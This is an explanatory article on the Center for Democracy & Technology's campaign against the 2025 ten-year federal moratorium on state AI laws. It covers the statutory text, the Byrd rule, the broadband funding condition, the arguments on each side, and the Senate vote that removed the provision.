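# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

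## The moratorium proposal and the House vote, May 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The provision became known as the AI moratorium. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, opposed it until the Senate removed it from the bill by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The dispute was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The two sides disagreed about whether states should keep enforcing their own AI laws while Congress had written almost none, though few people on either side wanted no rules at all.

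CDT was founded in 1994, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Center for Democracy and Technology*. It is a nonpartisan organization that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. Its lawyers and technologists argue before policymakers and courts in the US and Europe and press companies to change their products, according to Aspen Digital's *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a profile of CDT's president and chief executive. Samir Jain is its vice president of policy. Travis Hall, its director for state engagement, came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in the Commerce Department. In CDT's newsletter *CDT Marks the ADA's 35th Anniversary* (2025), he called the moratorium fight his proudest moment at CDT. Matthew Scherer is senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology. Ariana Aboulafia works on technology and disability, and Eric Null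 spoke for CDT on the broadband condition that Senate Republicans later added.

CDT also runs an AI Governance Lab, which it launched in 2023 and which Miranda Bogen directs, but it did not present the campaign against the moratorium as the Lab's work. In *CDT's Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an email to supporters, CDT listed the moratorium under its help to lawmakers, apart from the Lab's research on AI agents and safety training. None of the six people above is among the leaders on CDT's page *CDT AI Governance Leadership Team and Lab Advisory Committee*.

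### State AI laws in spring 2025

The most ambitious state law was Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed a year earlier. It governs the use of AI in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its breadth annoyed people who later supported the moratorium. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that legislators had felt obliged to specify that calculators and spellcheckers were not AI unless they became a substantial factor in such a decision. Chilson was one of eight contributors to Hendrix's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (2025), a collection of comments from both sides.

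Utah had taken a lighter approach. As Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy described it in the same collection, the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act requires people in regulated occupations to disclose when a client is dealing with an AI. It makes businesses liable when their AI breaks consumer protection law without proper disclosure. Utah also bars companies that offer therapy chatbots from selling the personal information they collect.

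Most of the other laws were narrower still. According to Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, two-thirds of the states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography, and half had laws on deceptive election material. Tennessee and California had protected artists against unauthorized use of their likenesses.

Supporters of the moratorium cited more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in the first five months of 2025, though most state bills never become law. The consumer group Public Citizen counted existing laws instead and found at least 200 that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These laws ranged from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars.

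### The text of Section 43201(c)

The moratorium was one subsection of a spending provision, Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, which came directly after instructions for auctioning radio spectrum. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models that make the department more efficient, and improve cybersecurity. Subsection (c) dealt with three kinds of technology: AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. For ten years from enactment, no state "or political subdivision thereof" (a city, a county, a school district) could enforce its own rules "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" any of them that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban applied whether or not a state received any of the money.

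The ban applied only to enforcement. State legislatures could still have passed AI laws, although the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* called this unlikely if states could not enforce them. The ban did not distinguish between existing and future laws.

The ban's scope depended on its definitions. An AI system was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran wholly or partly on AI. Chilson, who supported the provision, conceded that its definition of AI arguably covered advanced spreadsheets and databases. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced an output such as a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A system could therefore qualify without using AI. An ordinary credit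 score fits the definition, as does software that ranks job applicants.

A "rule of construction" then set out what states could go on enforcing. It protected a law that

- had the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI, or of streamlining procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement to help its adoption;
- put no substantive requirement on AI (on its design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or taxation, for example) unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions; and
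- charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Lawyers soon disagreed over whether that "and" meant a law had to meet all three conditions. A separate exception covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty.

The moratorium's effect on some laws was fairly clear. Colorado's SB 24-205 singles out AI for special duties, and both Chilson and an opponent, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, read the text as blocking it. A state could still have prosecuted someone for making a sexual deepfake where that was a crime, but a purely civil remedy aimed at AI images would have been at risk. In their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, considered a state that amends its general data privacy statute to require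 impact assessments only from companies using AI models. They thought the statute would survive but the amendment might not.

The wording had changed before the House vote. The May 11 draft, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), barred enforcement of any law "regulating" AI, with no mention of interstate commerce and no exception for criminal penalties. Its definition of an AI system also included "software" and "application", which the House-passed text left out. That deletion probably changed little, since "tool" and "utility" remained. A committee spokesperson told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the updates followed consultations (*Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

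### Preemption with no federal standard

Congress can override state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above it. When a statute explicitly bars states from doing something, as Section 43201(c) did, lawyers call it express preemption. Congress often combines express preemption with federal rules. For example, states may not set requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices in detail. The moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with a federal AI law. Congress could have passed one at any time during the ten years, but it would not have been required to.

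Supporters answered that Congress had done this before, and they were partly right. Frazier and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which removed state barriers to competition. They also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while the federal government loosened its own controls.

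These precedents are narrower than the moratorium. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) lists many state rules that the 1978 act left alone, including those on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. Bullock wrote that a ban on every state law "regulating airplanes" would have been out of the question. Airlines and aircraft were also decades old by then, so Congress knew fairly well which powers it was removing. Bullock found the moratorium unprecedented because it both covered a very broad category of state law and offered no replacement. None of the supporters' examples has both features.

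### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority after limited debate. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans did not have 60 seats. A stand-alone moratorium would therefore have needed Democratic votes, and the law professor Gabriel Weil judged that it almost certainly would not have gotten enough.

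The Byrd rule, named after the late Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits this shortcut by keeping provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Before the bill reaches the floor, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears both parties and advises which provisions break the rule, and the majority usually drops them.

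A provision with no direct budget effect can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect, which explains why the ban on state laws shared a section with money for Commerce Department computers. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP thought the committee was preparing to argue that the department could not modernize efficiently if conflicting state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made much the same argument in committee. Supporters also argued that a uniform national market would raise growth and, with it, federal tax revenue.

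Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found neither connection credible. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised that a higher federal minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill because its budget effects, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to be substantial, were incidental to a broad change in labor policy. Any revenue from an AI moratorium would have been far more speculative than those effects. The dates in the House text did not help the "necessary condition" argument either, since the $500 million lapsed on September 30, 2034, while a ban of ten years from enactment would have run well into 2035. However, Weil was judging the House version, and Senate Republicans rewrote the provision around broadband money before the parliamentarian ruled on it.

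### Sponsors and the House vote

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" moratorium modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. His version would have limited burdensome new federal mandates as well as state ones. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, adopted the phrase at a hearing on May 8, 2025, when he asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period "or some form of federal preemption". Sam Altman of OpenAI was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant but liked the idea of "one federal approach focused on light touch". The executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave agreed. Because Cruz's question combined two different proposals, their answers are weak evidence that the industry wanted this particular ban.

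Three days later Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text. Obernolte became the moratorium's main defender on the committee. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," he told members, adding that nobody wanted the moratorium to last the full ten years because Congress should pass its own framework before then. The Center for Data Innovation backed the provision on the day of the markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. It warned in Omaar's *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness* of a fragmented set of state rules, the "patchwork" argument that supporters made throughout. Although he had signed the Colorado law, Polis also supported a moratorium, but a spokesman said the governor would prefer one lasting two to four years.

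The markup began on May 13. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium and called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that his amendment failed 24 to 29. The committee approved the text 29 to 24 early on May 14.

The House Budget Committee voted down the larger bill on May 16, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, but reversed itself late on May 18. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, complained the next morning that Republicans had advanced the ban "while America was sleeping".

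On the morning of May 22, the House passed H.R. 1 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. Every yes vote came from a Republican, and two Republicans joined all the voting Democrats against it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). Members were voting on a huge tax and spending package, so the result is weak evidence of their views on state AI laws. The committee vote on Pallone's amendment is better evidence, and it split along the same party lines.

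Obernolte later played down how serious the attempt had been. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), he called the provision "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He was speaking seven months after the Senate removed it, when a modest account of its aims was convenient. His remark at the markup that nobody wanted a full ten years is consistent with that account, but supporters also tried to build a Byrd rule defense, which a provision meant only to send a message would hardly have needed.

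## CDT's case against the House text, May and June 2025

CDT was one of more than 140 organizations that sent House leaders a joint letter on May 19, 2025, before the House voted. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories ranged from nurses' unions and school superintendents to Mozilla and a group of Amazon employees. CDT also signed a letter that civil rights groups sent to the Senate on June 12. Both letters had to suit dozens of organizations, so CDT's own reasoning is clearer in what its staff wrote and said during the same weeks.

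### How far the definitions reached

Matthew Scherer made CDT's broadest claim in Hendrix's collection, which came out the day after the vote. He argued from the definition of an automated decision system that the moratorium covered any use of data-driven technology in any decision, even scheduling a meeting or a shipment of goods. Under his reading, a school board could not have stopped students from writing their papers with chatbots. A state could not have outlawed a new kind of AI-enabled scam or required human review before a hospital acted on an AI's treatment recommendation. Scherer doubted that any list of exemptions could fix this, because nobody could list the risks of the next ten years in advance.

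Scherer's paraphrase of the definition left out its conditions on the type of process and output, which might exclude a basic calendar program. His more serious examples still hold, since a chatbot is an AI system on any reading of the definition.

Neil Chilson, the moratorium supporter at the Abundance Institute, answered that broad definitions do little harm in a moratorium. When a law imposes duties on "AI", a broad definition leaves businesses unsure whether their software is covered, whereas the moratorium applies only to state rules that single out AI. This is a fair response to the concern about shipping schedules, because ordinary freight rules do not mention AI, but it does not resolve the concern about schools and hospitals. A ban on chatbots in homework singles out AI, so the moratorium would block it even by Chilson's test.

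The supporters advised states to write technology-neutral laws. A school board, for example, could ban outside help of every kind. But Frazier and Thierer's example shows how hard this could be. They suggested that instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state might strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. The House text covers automated decision systems by name, so it would probably have blocked that law too. Thierer, writing alone in Hendrix's collection, even praised the moratorium for limiting the use of automated decision-making rules as "backdoor AI regulation."

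The most careful test of Scherer's claim came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had signed the May 19 letter. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) compared 16 enacted state laws with the House text and the similar Senate draft of June 5. He judged that the moratorium would likely void six of them, would possibly void eight and was unlikely to void two. The two unlikely to be voided govern how California and New Hampshire agencies use AI, which Haykel did not think was interstate commerce. The eight that might be voided include Texas's data privacy law and New York's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for children. Haykel did not think the drafters were targeting such laws, but he found that the plain wording could cover them. His results support CDT's view that the text was broad, but he rated half the laws as only possibly void,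 which is much weaker than Scherer's suggestion that hardly any law touching AI could escape.

The House text also went further than Thierer's original "learning period" proposal. That proposal would have let states impose transparency requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*. The House text listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone.

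### No federal law to fall back on

Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president, objected mainly to blocking state laws without a federal replacement. At a 2025 policy retreat run by IAPP and the Berkman Klein Center, she said the ban could be seen as a ten-year "free pass", IAPP reported. She distinguished harmonizing rules across jurisdictions from stopping states that were protecting their citizens when no one at the federal level was, a narrower position than opposing all preemption.

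In the May 19 letter, the signatories went further and called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". They wrote that even a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause harm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This was an overstatement, because federal law would still have applied and the text exempted at least some general state laws. However, the signatories were writing about the committee's text of May 14, which did not yet exempt criminal penalties. The House Rules Committee added that exemption shortly before the vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

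The same letter contains a better argument. To enforce an ordinary discrimination or negligence law against an AI company, a state has to find out how the company's system works. If the state cannot require AI companies to document their systems, its general laws may survive but be very hard to enforce. The letter gives no example of a case that failed for this reason, but the argument is consistent with the House text, and supporters of the moratorium who relied on general laws needed to answer it.

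Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would create a regulatory vacuum. They argued that product liability, civil rights law, bans on deceptive practices and the federal agencies would all remain. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, told Senate leaders on June 24 that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework.

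The value of that depended on whether Congress would use the time. CDT's case was strong on this point. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* described Congress as nowhere near passing comprehensive guardrails. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored Texas's privacy law, told IAPP that Congress was "quite a ways away" from a law that would protect his constituents.

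The letter's evidence that states were acting against real harms is more mixed. The signatories cited news reports on sexual deepfakes, biased medical software and chatbots that had sexualized conversations with minors. They supported the claim that chatbots had encouraged children to hurt themselves and others with an NPR story about a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Jake Karr of New York University pointed out in Hendrix's collection that plaintiffs had already had some success suing Character.AI under long-standing state tort and consumer protection law. The case is therefore evidence of harm but weak evidence that states need AI-specific laws.

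The signatories also named seven states whose attorneys general had shown interest in enforcing their own laws against AI companies. For Alabama, they cited a press release in which the attorney general urged Congress to ban the Chinese AI platform DeepSeek from government devices, a request unrelated to enforcing Alabama law. For Massachusetts, they cited the attorney general's advisory on how existing law applies to AI. Thierer quoted Massachusetts's 2024 guidance for the opposite purpose, to show that states did not need new laws.

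### Discrimination and disability

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which has over 240 member groups, led the June 12 letter and published it as *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. Its 60 signatories include the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and CDT. The groups asked senators to remove the moratorium entirely, saying it "cannot be saved through edits".

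Their evidence that automated systems discriminate is good. They cited a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that facial recognition algorithms falsely matched Black and East Asian people more often than white people. Six of the seven people then known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. The groups also cited research on screening software that had unfairly recommended rejecting qualified Black and Latino renters. They relied on a 2022 article that Givens had co-written for the claim that algorithms had cut disabled people off from public benefits. Colorado, Washington and Virginia had responded to the problems with facial recognition by requiring independent testing or accuracy standards, and a broad reading of H.R. 1 could have stopped them from enforcing those rules.

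The groups had much less support for their claims about general laws. They wrote that the moratorium could inhibit enforcement of state civil rights laws and could even "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws". Their only source for these effects was *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, an essay by a civil rights lawyer (Brody, 2025). Other opponents were less sure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought it reasonable to read one of the exceptions as preserving state privacy law, but she warned against counting on courts to agree, according to the institute's *Californians would lose AI protections under bill advancing in Congress*.

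CDT's own contribution to this argument was about disability. Aboulafia and Hall (2025), in *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here's How*, drew on earlier CDT research that found automated hiring tools, such as video interviews and personality tests, disproportionately screen out disabled applicants. Facial recognition often fails on people who are blind or have facial differences, partly because the training data include too few of them. Some schools use testing software with built-in facial recognition, so this failure can keep a student from taking an exam. Tenant-screening scores can count medical debt against an applicant, and disabled people are twice as likely as others to have past-due medical debt.

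Aboulafia and Hall acknowledged that the Americans with Disabilities Act already gives victims of such discrimination some recourse. They also relied partly on bills that states had not yet passed, such as those on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. Their strongest example is an enacted Illinois law, HB 3773, which Haykel rated likely to be voided. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions.

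The moratorium would have removed HB 3773's duty to notify even if, as supporters could argue, it left in place Illinois's general ban on employment discrimination, which HB 3773 amends. Losing that duty would also have weakened the general ban, because people who do not know that software rejected their applications are unlikely to sue over it.

### Trust and the pace of adoption

The May 19 signatories also argued that regulation helps AI spread. They wrote that people will only benefit from AI "if people have a reason to trust it", and that holding companies accountable for harm ultimately speeds up innovation and adoption. They mentioned the industrial revolution and the automobile but cited no source for either. The June 12 letter and CDT's newsletter *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) repeated the point without evidence.

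The Consumer Technology Association also used a historical analogy, writing that Congress blocked state interference with the internet in the 1990s and America went on to lead the digital revolution. This analogy is no better as evidence, since many other things also helped American internet companies. Testing the claim about trust would require comparing adoption under stricter and looser rules, which neither side did.

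### The supporters' case

The moratorium's supporters mainly objected to the number of state AI laws. States considered 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, according to Reason's *The Senate Is One Step Closer To Passing a 10-Year Moratorium*, and legislators had proposed 1,000 more in 2025. Thierer warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". The Consumer Technology Association called many of the bills overlapping, inconsistent or contradictory, though it gave no examples. The association, more than 80% of whose members are small businesses, argued that the costs would fall hardest on startups, which might spend more on compliance than on building a product. It also said that China had a unified national strategy and that the United States would fall behind if it let a patchwork develop.

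Frazier and Thierer gave the example of New York and Illinois, which were each considering a bill that would make AI developers follow that state's own reporting rules and undergo regular outside audits. They argued that two such laws might be bearable, but that the costs would add up quickly for smaller labs. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, similarly said at the retreat where Givens spoke that the patchwork of state privacy laws was manageable because the laws share concepts, but that a patchwork of rules for the most advanced AI models would be "really damaging".

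Chilson and his colleague Taylor Barkley illustrated the size of the costs with rules proposed by California's privacy agency, which would require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions. The agency itself estimated that the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year on average, with job losses peaking at roughly 126,000 by 2030. These estimates cover one state's rules and do not measure what businesses lose when states disagree, which is the patchwork problem. A federal rule with the same content could have cost more.

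Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports disputed that there was much of a patchwork. Most state AI laws cover narrow uses such as self-driving cars, facial recognition or mental health chatbots, and he thought a typical AI developer might not have to comply with any of them. Supporters of the moratorium did not show how many enacted laws a single company has to follow or where those laws conflict, which would be a better measure than the number of pending bills.

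Supporters also appealed to the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Because AI products cross state lines, Thierer saw state AI rules as interference with "interstate algorithmic commerce". Without a federal statute, companies could not expect much help from the courts, which helps explain why supporters wanted Congress to act. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that state laws generally do not violate the Commerce Clause unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

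Finally, the moratorium's supporters argued that existing general laws would still protect people. CDT had warned that states might no longer be able to enforce "even basic consumer protection and anti-fraud laws" where an AI system was involved. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied in Reason that privacy, consumer protection and fraud laws "still apply to AI companies". The Consumer Technology Association told senators that states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks as long as they did so in technology-neutral ways.

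### Three laws under the House text

Whether CDT or Rinehart was right about the House text depends largely on how a court would read its exemptions. The text let states keep enforcing a law under three conditions joined by "and": the law (i) mainly serves to remove obstacles to AI, (ii) puts no special requirements on AI, and (iii) charges no special fees. Criminal penalties have a separate exemption.

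The House text would clearly have barred Colorado from enforcing SB 24-205, which requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The law fails the first two conditions because it was not written to remove obstacles to AI and its requirements apply only to AI. Its penalties are also civil rather than criminal.

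Virginia's HB 2124 makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation, and it also lets the person depicted sue for damages. Under the moratorium, the state could still have prosecuted offenders, but Haykel thought the moratorium might void the right to sue. A company defending such a suit would say that the law targets AI. Virginia could reply that the law treats other ways of faking a video the same. But the moratorium's exemption for such laws only helps if non-AI systems "provide comparable functions", and Brookman argued that realistic deepfakes exist only because of AI.

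The third law is an ordinary state statute against deceptive business practices, enforced through civil suits. If a company used a chatbot to cheat its customers, Chilson would say that the moratorium does not apply to the statute because the statute does not single out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed. He wrote that to regulate something is to control it by rules, and that speed limits regulate trucks and bicycles without singling out either. On his reading, the statute needs an exemption. It meets the second and third conditions because it treats chatbots and human salespeople alike and charges no fee. But it fails the first, because legislators did not pass it to remove obstacles to AI, and the "and" joining the conditions means that a law must meet all three.

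| State law | If a law must meet all three conditions | If AI-friendly laws and neutral laws are exempt separately |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Virginia HB 2124, criminal part | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Virginia HB 2124, right to sue | Blocked | Uncertain |
| Civil anti-fraud statute | Blocked, if it "regulates" AI | Enforceable |

Supporters assumed the reading in the last column. Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as separate exemptions, as did IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. According to Venzke, one representative insisted at a hearing that consumer protection laws were safe and told critics to "read the freaking bill". Venzke noted that the House had revised other parts of the provision but not the "and".

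Brody, who shared the strict reading, pointed out that under it hardly any law could meet both of the first two conditions, because the first requires special treatment of AI and the second forbids it. The exemption would then protect almost no laws, not even the AI-friendly ones its drafters clearly wanted to keep. A court might well reject that result. Frazier and Thierer also noted that courts sometimes presume Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so, though lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

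Replacing "and" with "or" would not have fixed the House text because, as Brody noted, any law without a special fee would then have been exempt, even laws like Colorado's. Senate Republicans eventually put an "or" into their own version, which was structured differently. According to an update to *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (Brody, 2025), this change appeared to let states enforce generally applicable laws. CDT's warning about fraud laws therefore rested on a reasonable reading of the House text, though not the only one.

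Even with a better-drafted list, the text would still have contained the phrase "comparable functions". Brody's example was a law against landlords using software to raise rents unfairly, a practice that may have no equivalent without a computer. Courts would have had little precedent for interpreting the exemption for "generally applicable" laws. Just Security wrote that such an exemption has "no pedigree in preemption statutes", though it was discussing a 2026 proposal that used the same phrase.

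The moratorium's effect on state privacy laws was also uncertain. Steve Elkins, the Democrat who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block its provisions on profiling, although they never mention AI. Collin Walke, who had led the work on a privacy law in the Oklahoma House, did not expect the moratorium to affect existing state privacy laws. It was also unclear whether "no State ... may enforce" covered lawsuits between private parties. Brody thought it did, because state courts would be applying state law. He expected courts to take at least five to ten years to settle the moratorium's scope, by which time it might have expired.

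## The Senate versions and the 99–1 vote, June and July 2025

In the Senate, opponents of the moratorium could also argue that it did not belong in a budget bill. Travis Hall discussed the Byrd rule for CDT on May 20, two days before the House vote, in a post titled "Throw the AI Regulations Ban Out With the Byrd Bath Water". "Byrd bath" is Senate slang for the parliamentarian's review of a reconciliation bill. Haykel cited Hall's post when he warned that defeating the moratorium on procedural grounds might not end the matter, because lawmakers already planned similar measures in stand-alone bills.

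### The broadband condition

On June 5, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee released a version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42.45 billion that pays states to extend internet access. The House's outright ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, and a condition on federal spending had a better chance of complying.

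The June 5 draft was harsher than the House text in that it dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, as Haykel noted. That exemption had protected laws such as the criminal part of Virginia's HB 2124. It was also unclear how much the draft depended on the broadband money. Haykel read it as a funding condition, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought it was still a stand-alone ban that would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Bobby Kogan, who directs the think tank's federal budget work, said such a ban "almost certainly runs afoul" of the Byrd rule.

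A later version gave BEAD another $500 million and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding. By June 22 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had advised that this version satisfied the Byrd rule, which surprised the Covington lawyers. Republicans could now keep the moratorium in the bill without 60 votes, but any senator could still propose an amendment to remove it, which would need only a simple majority.

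On June 25 the committee released updated text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". It would still have lasted ten years.

### Whether the condition reached all BEAD money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had already obligated the original $42.45 billion to the states. This legally committed the money to them but did not necessarily let them spend it yet. No state had received its full award, and none had obligated any of the money to the companies that would build the networks. Senators disagreed about whether the new condition could still apply to that $42.45 billion.

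Cruz said the condition applied only to states that sought a share of the new $500 million: "states that voluntarily seek these funds must agree to temporarily pause AI regulations". His office told Broadband Breakfast that the states' existing BEAD money was already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition "applies only to the unobligated $500M".

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said Cruz was wrong. In a memo to colleagues, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she cited two parts of the text. Under subsection (p), from the date of enactment, no BEAD money could "be obligated for expenditures of" a state or "any other subgrantee" that was not complying. She argued that this would freeze the whole program, since states had not yet obligated anything to builders. The other part let the NTIA "deobligate",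 or withdraw, grants from states that did not comply, then offer the money again with the AI condition attached. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD allocation and an AI disclosure law that the pause would cover.

The Center for American Progress agreed with most of this in a clause-by-clause reading, *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). It added that every state, even one that wanted none of the new money, would have to certify compliance in regular reports to the NTIA. It also quoted a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would enforce the condition. On the day Cruz released the "voluntary" text, Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it would be unlikely to do if states were free to decline.

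In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the legal research group LawAI, took a position between those of the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that subsection (p) covered only new money. They read its opening words, "on and after the date of enactment", as describing when Congress provided the funds. Cantwell's reading requires those words to describe when someone obligates the funds, which is arguably more natural grammatically.

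However, Bullock and Arnold thought Cantwell was clearly right about the power to withdraw grants, because that clause applied to all "grant funds" whatever their source or date. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if Commerce withdrew its original grant for another reason, such as poor performance, any new award of that money would come with the AI condition.

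On this reading, Cruz was right that states could decline the money, but he left out what a state would risk by accepting it. If Commerce had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah's share would have been less than $4 million. Utah would have risked $317 million to get it.

LawAI's lawyers were a little less certain in private. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a June 26 memo that they published later, Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote that courts would most likely, but not certainly, adopt this reading of the withdrawal clause.

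Arnold and Bullock's second objection was that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves. The text said that no state taking the money "may enforce" its AI laws, and it did not make the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, one of the precedents the moratorium's supporters cited. So even if Commerce ignored a violation, a company sued by a state could use the moratorium as a defense. Arnold and Bullock argued that this broke the Byrd rule, because a right for outsiders to block state laws is not a necessary condition of a grant between the federal government and a state.

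According to an update to the Center for American Progress article, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the text might violate the rules after all and had advised him to rewrite it. Republicans released new text the next day. The Center for American Progress thought the new text fixed nearly every problem with the existing BEAD money, but one phrase still worried the think tank. Arnold and Bullock maintained on June 30 that both problems they had identified remained.

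### CDT's objections to the condition

In a statement for CDT, which repeated it in its June newsletter, Eric Null said that even a narrower moratorium would make states choose between more money for internet access and ten years of protection from AI harms. He thought the two should happen "hand-in-hand". His argument did not depend on who was right about the $42.45 billion. His reference to states that "take more BEAD funding" is compatible with Cruz's account of a condition on new money.

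How hard the choice would have been depends on the amount, though. The new money was only 1.2% of the original fund, and a state that valued its AI laws could have turned down a few million dollars without much hardship. The choice would have been much harder if a state could lose its whole grant by refusing the money or by making a mistake later. Null also said that AI companies in states that took the money would have "no accountability" under state or federal law. That was an overstatement, like the May letter's claim of "total immunity".

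On June 25, CDT signed another joint letter, this one to Senate leaders. Demand Progress organized it, as it had the May letter to the House, and later said that more than 140 groups had joined. Much of the text came from the May letter, but the signatories added a paragraph on broadband. They called the condition on broadband funding "budgetary blackmail" and said that the threat to BEAD made the provision worse.

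They also rejected any compromise, saying "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable." CDT took the same position in its newsletter the next day. This position is consistent with the distinction Alexandra Reeve Givens had drawn in the spring between harmonizing rules and simply stopping the states. A group can reject every moratorium and still accept a federal law that sets standards and overrides some state ones.

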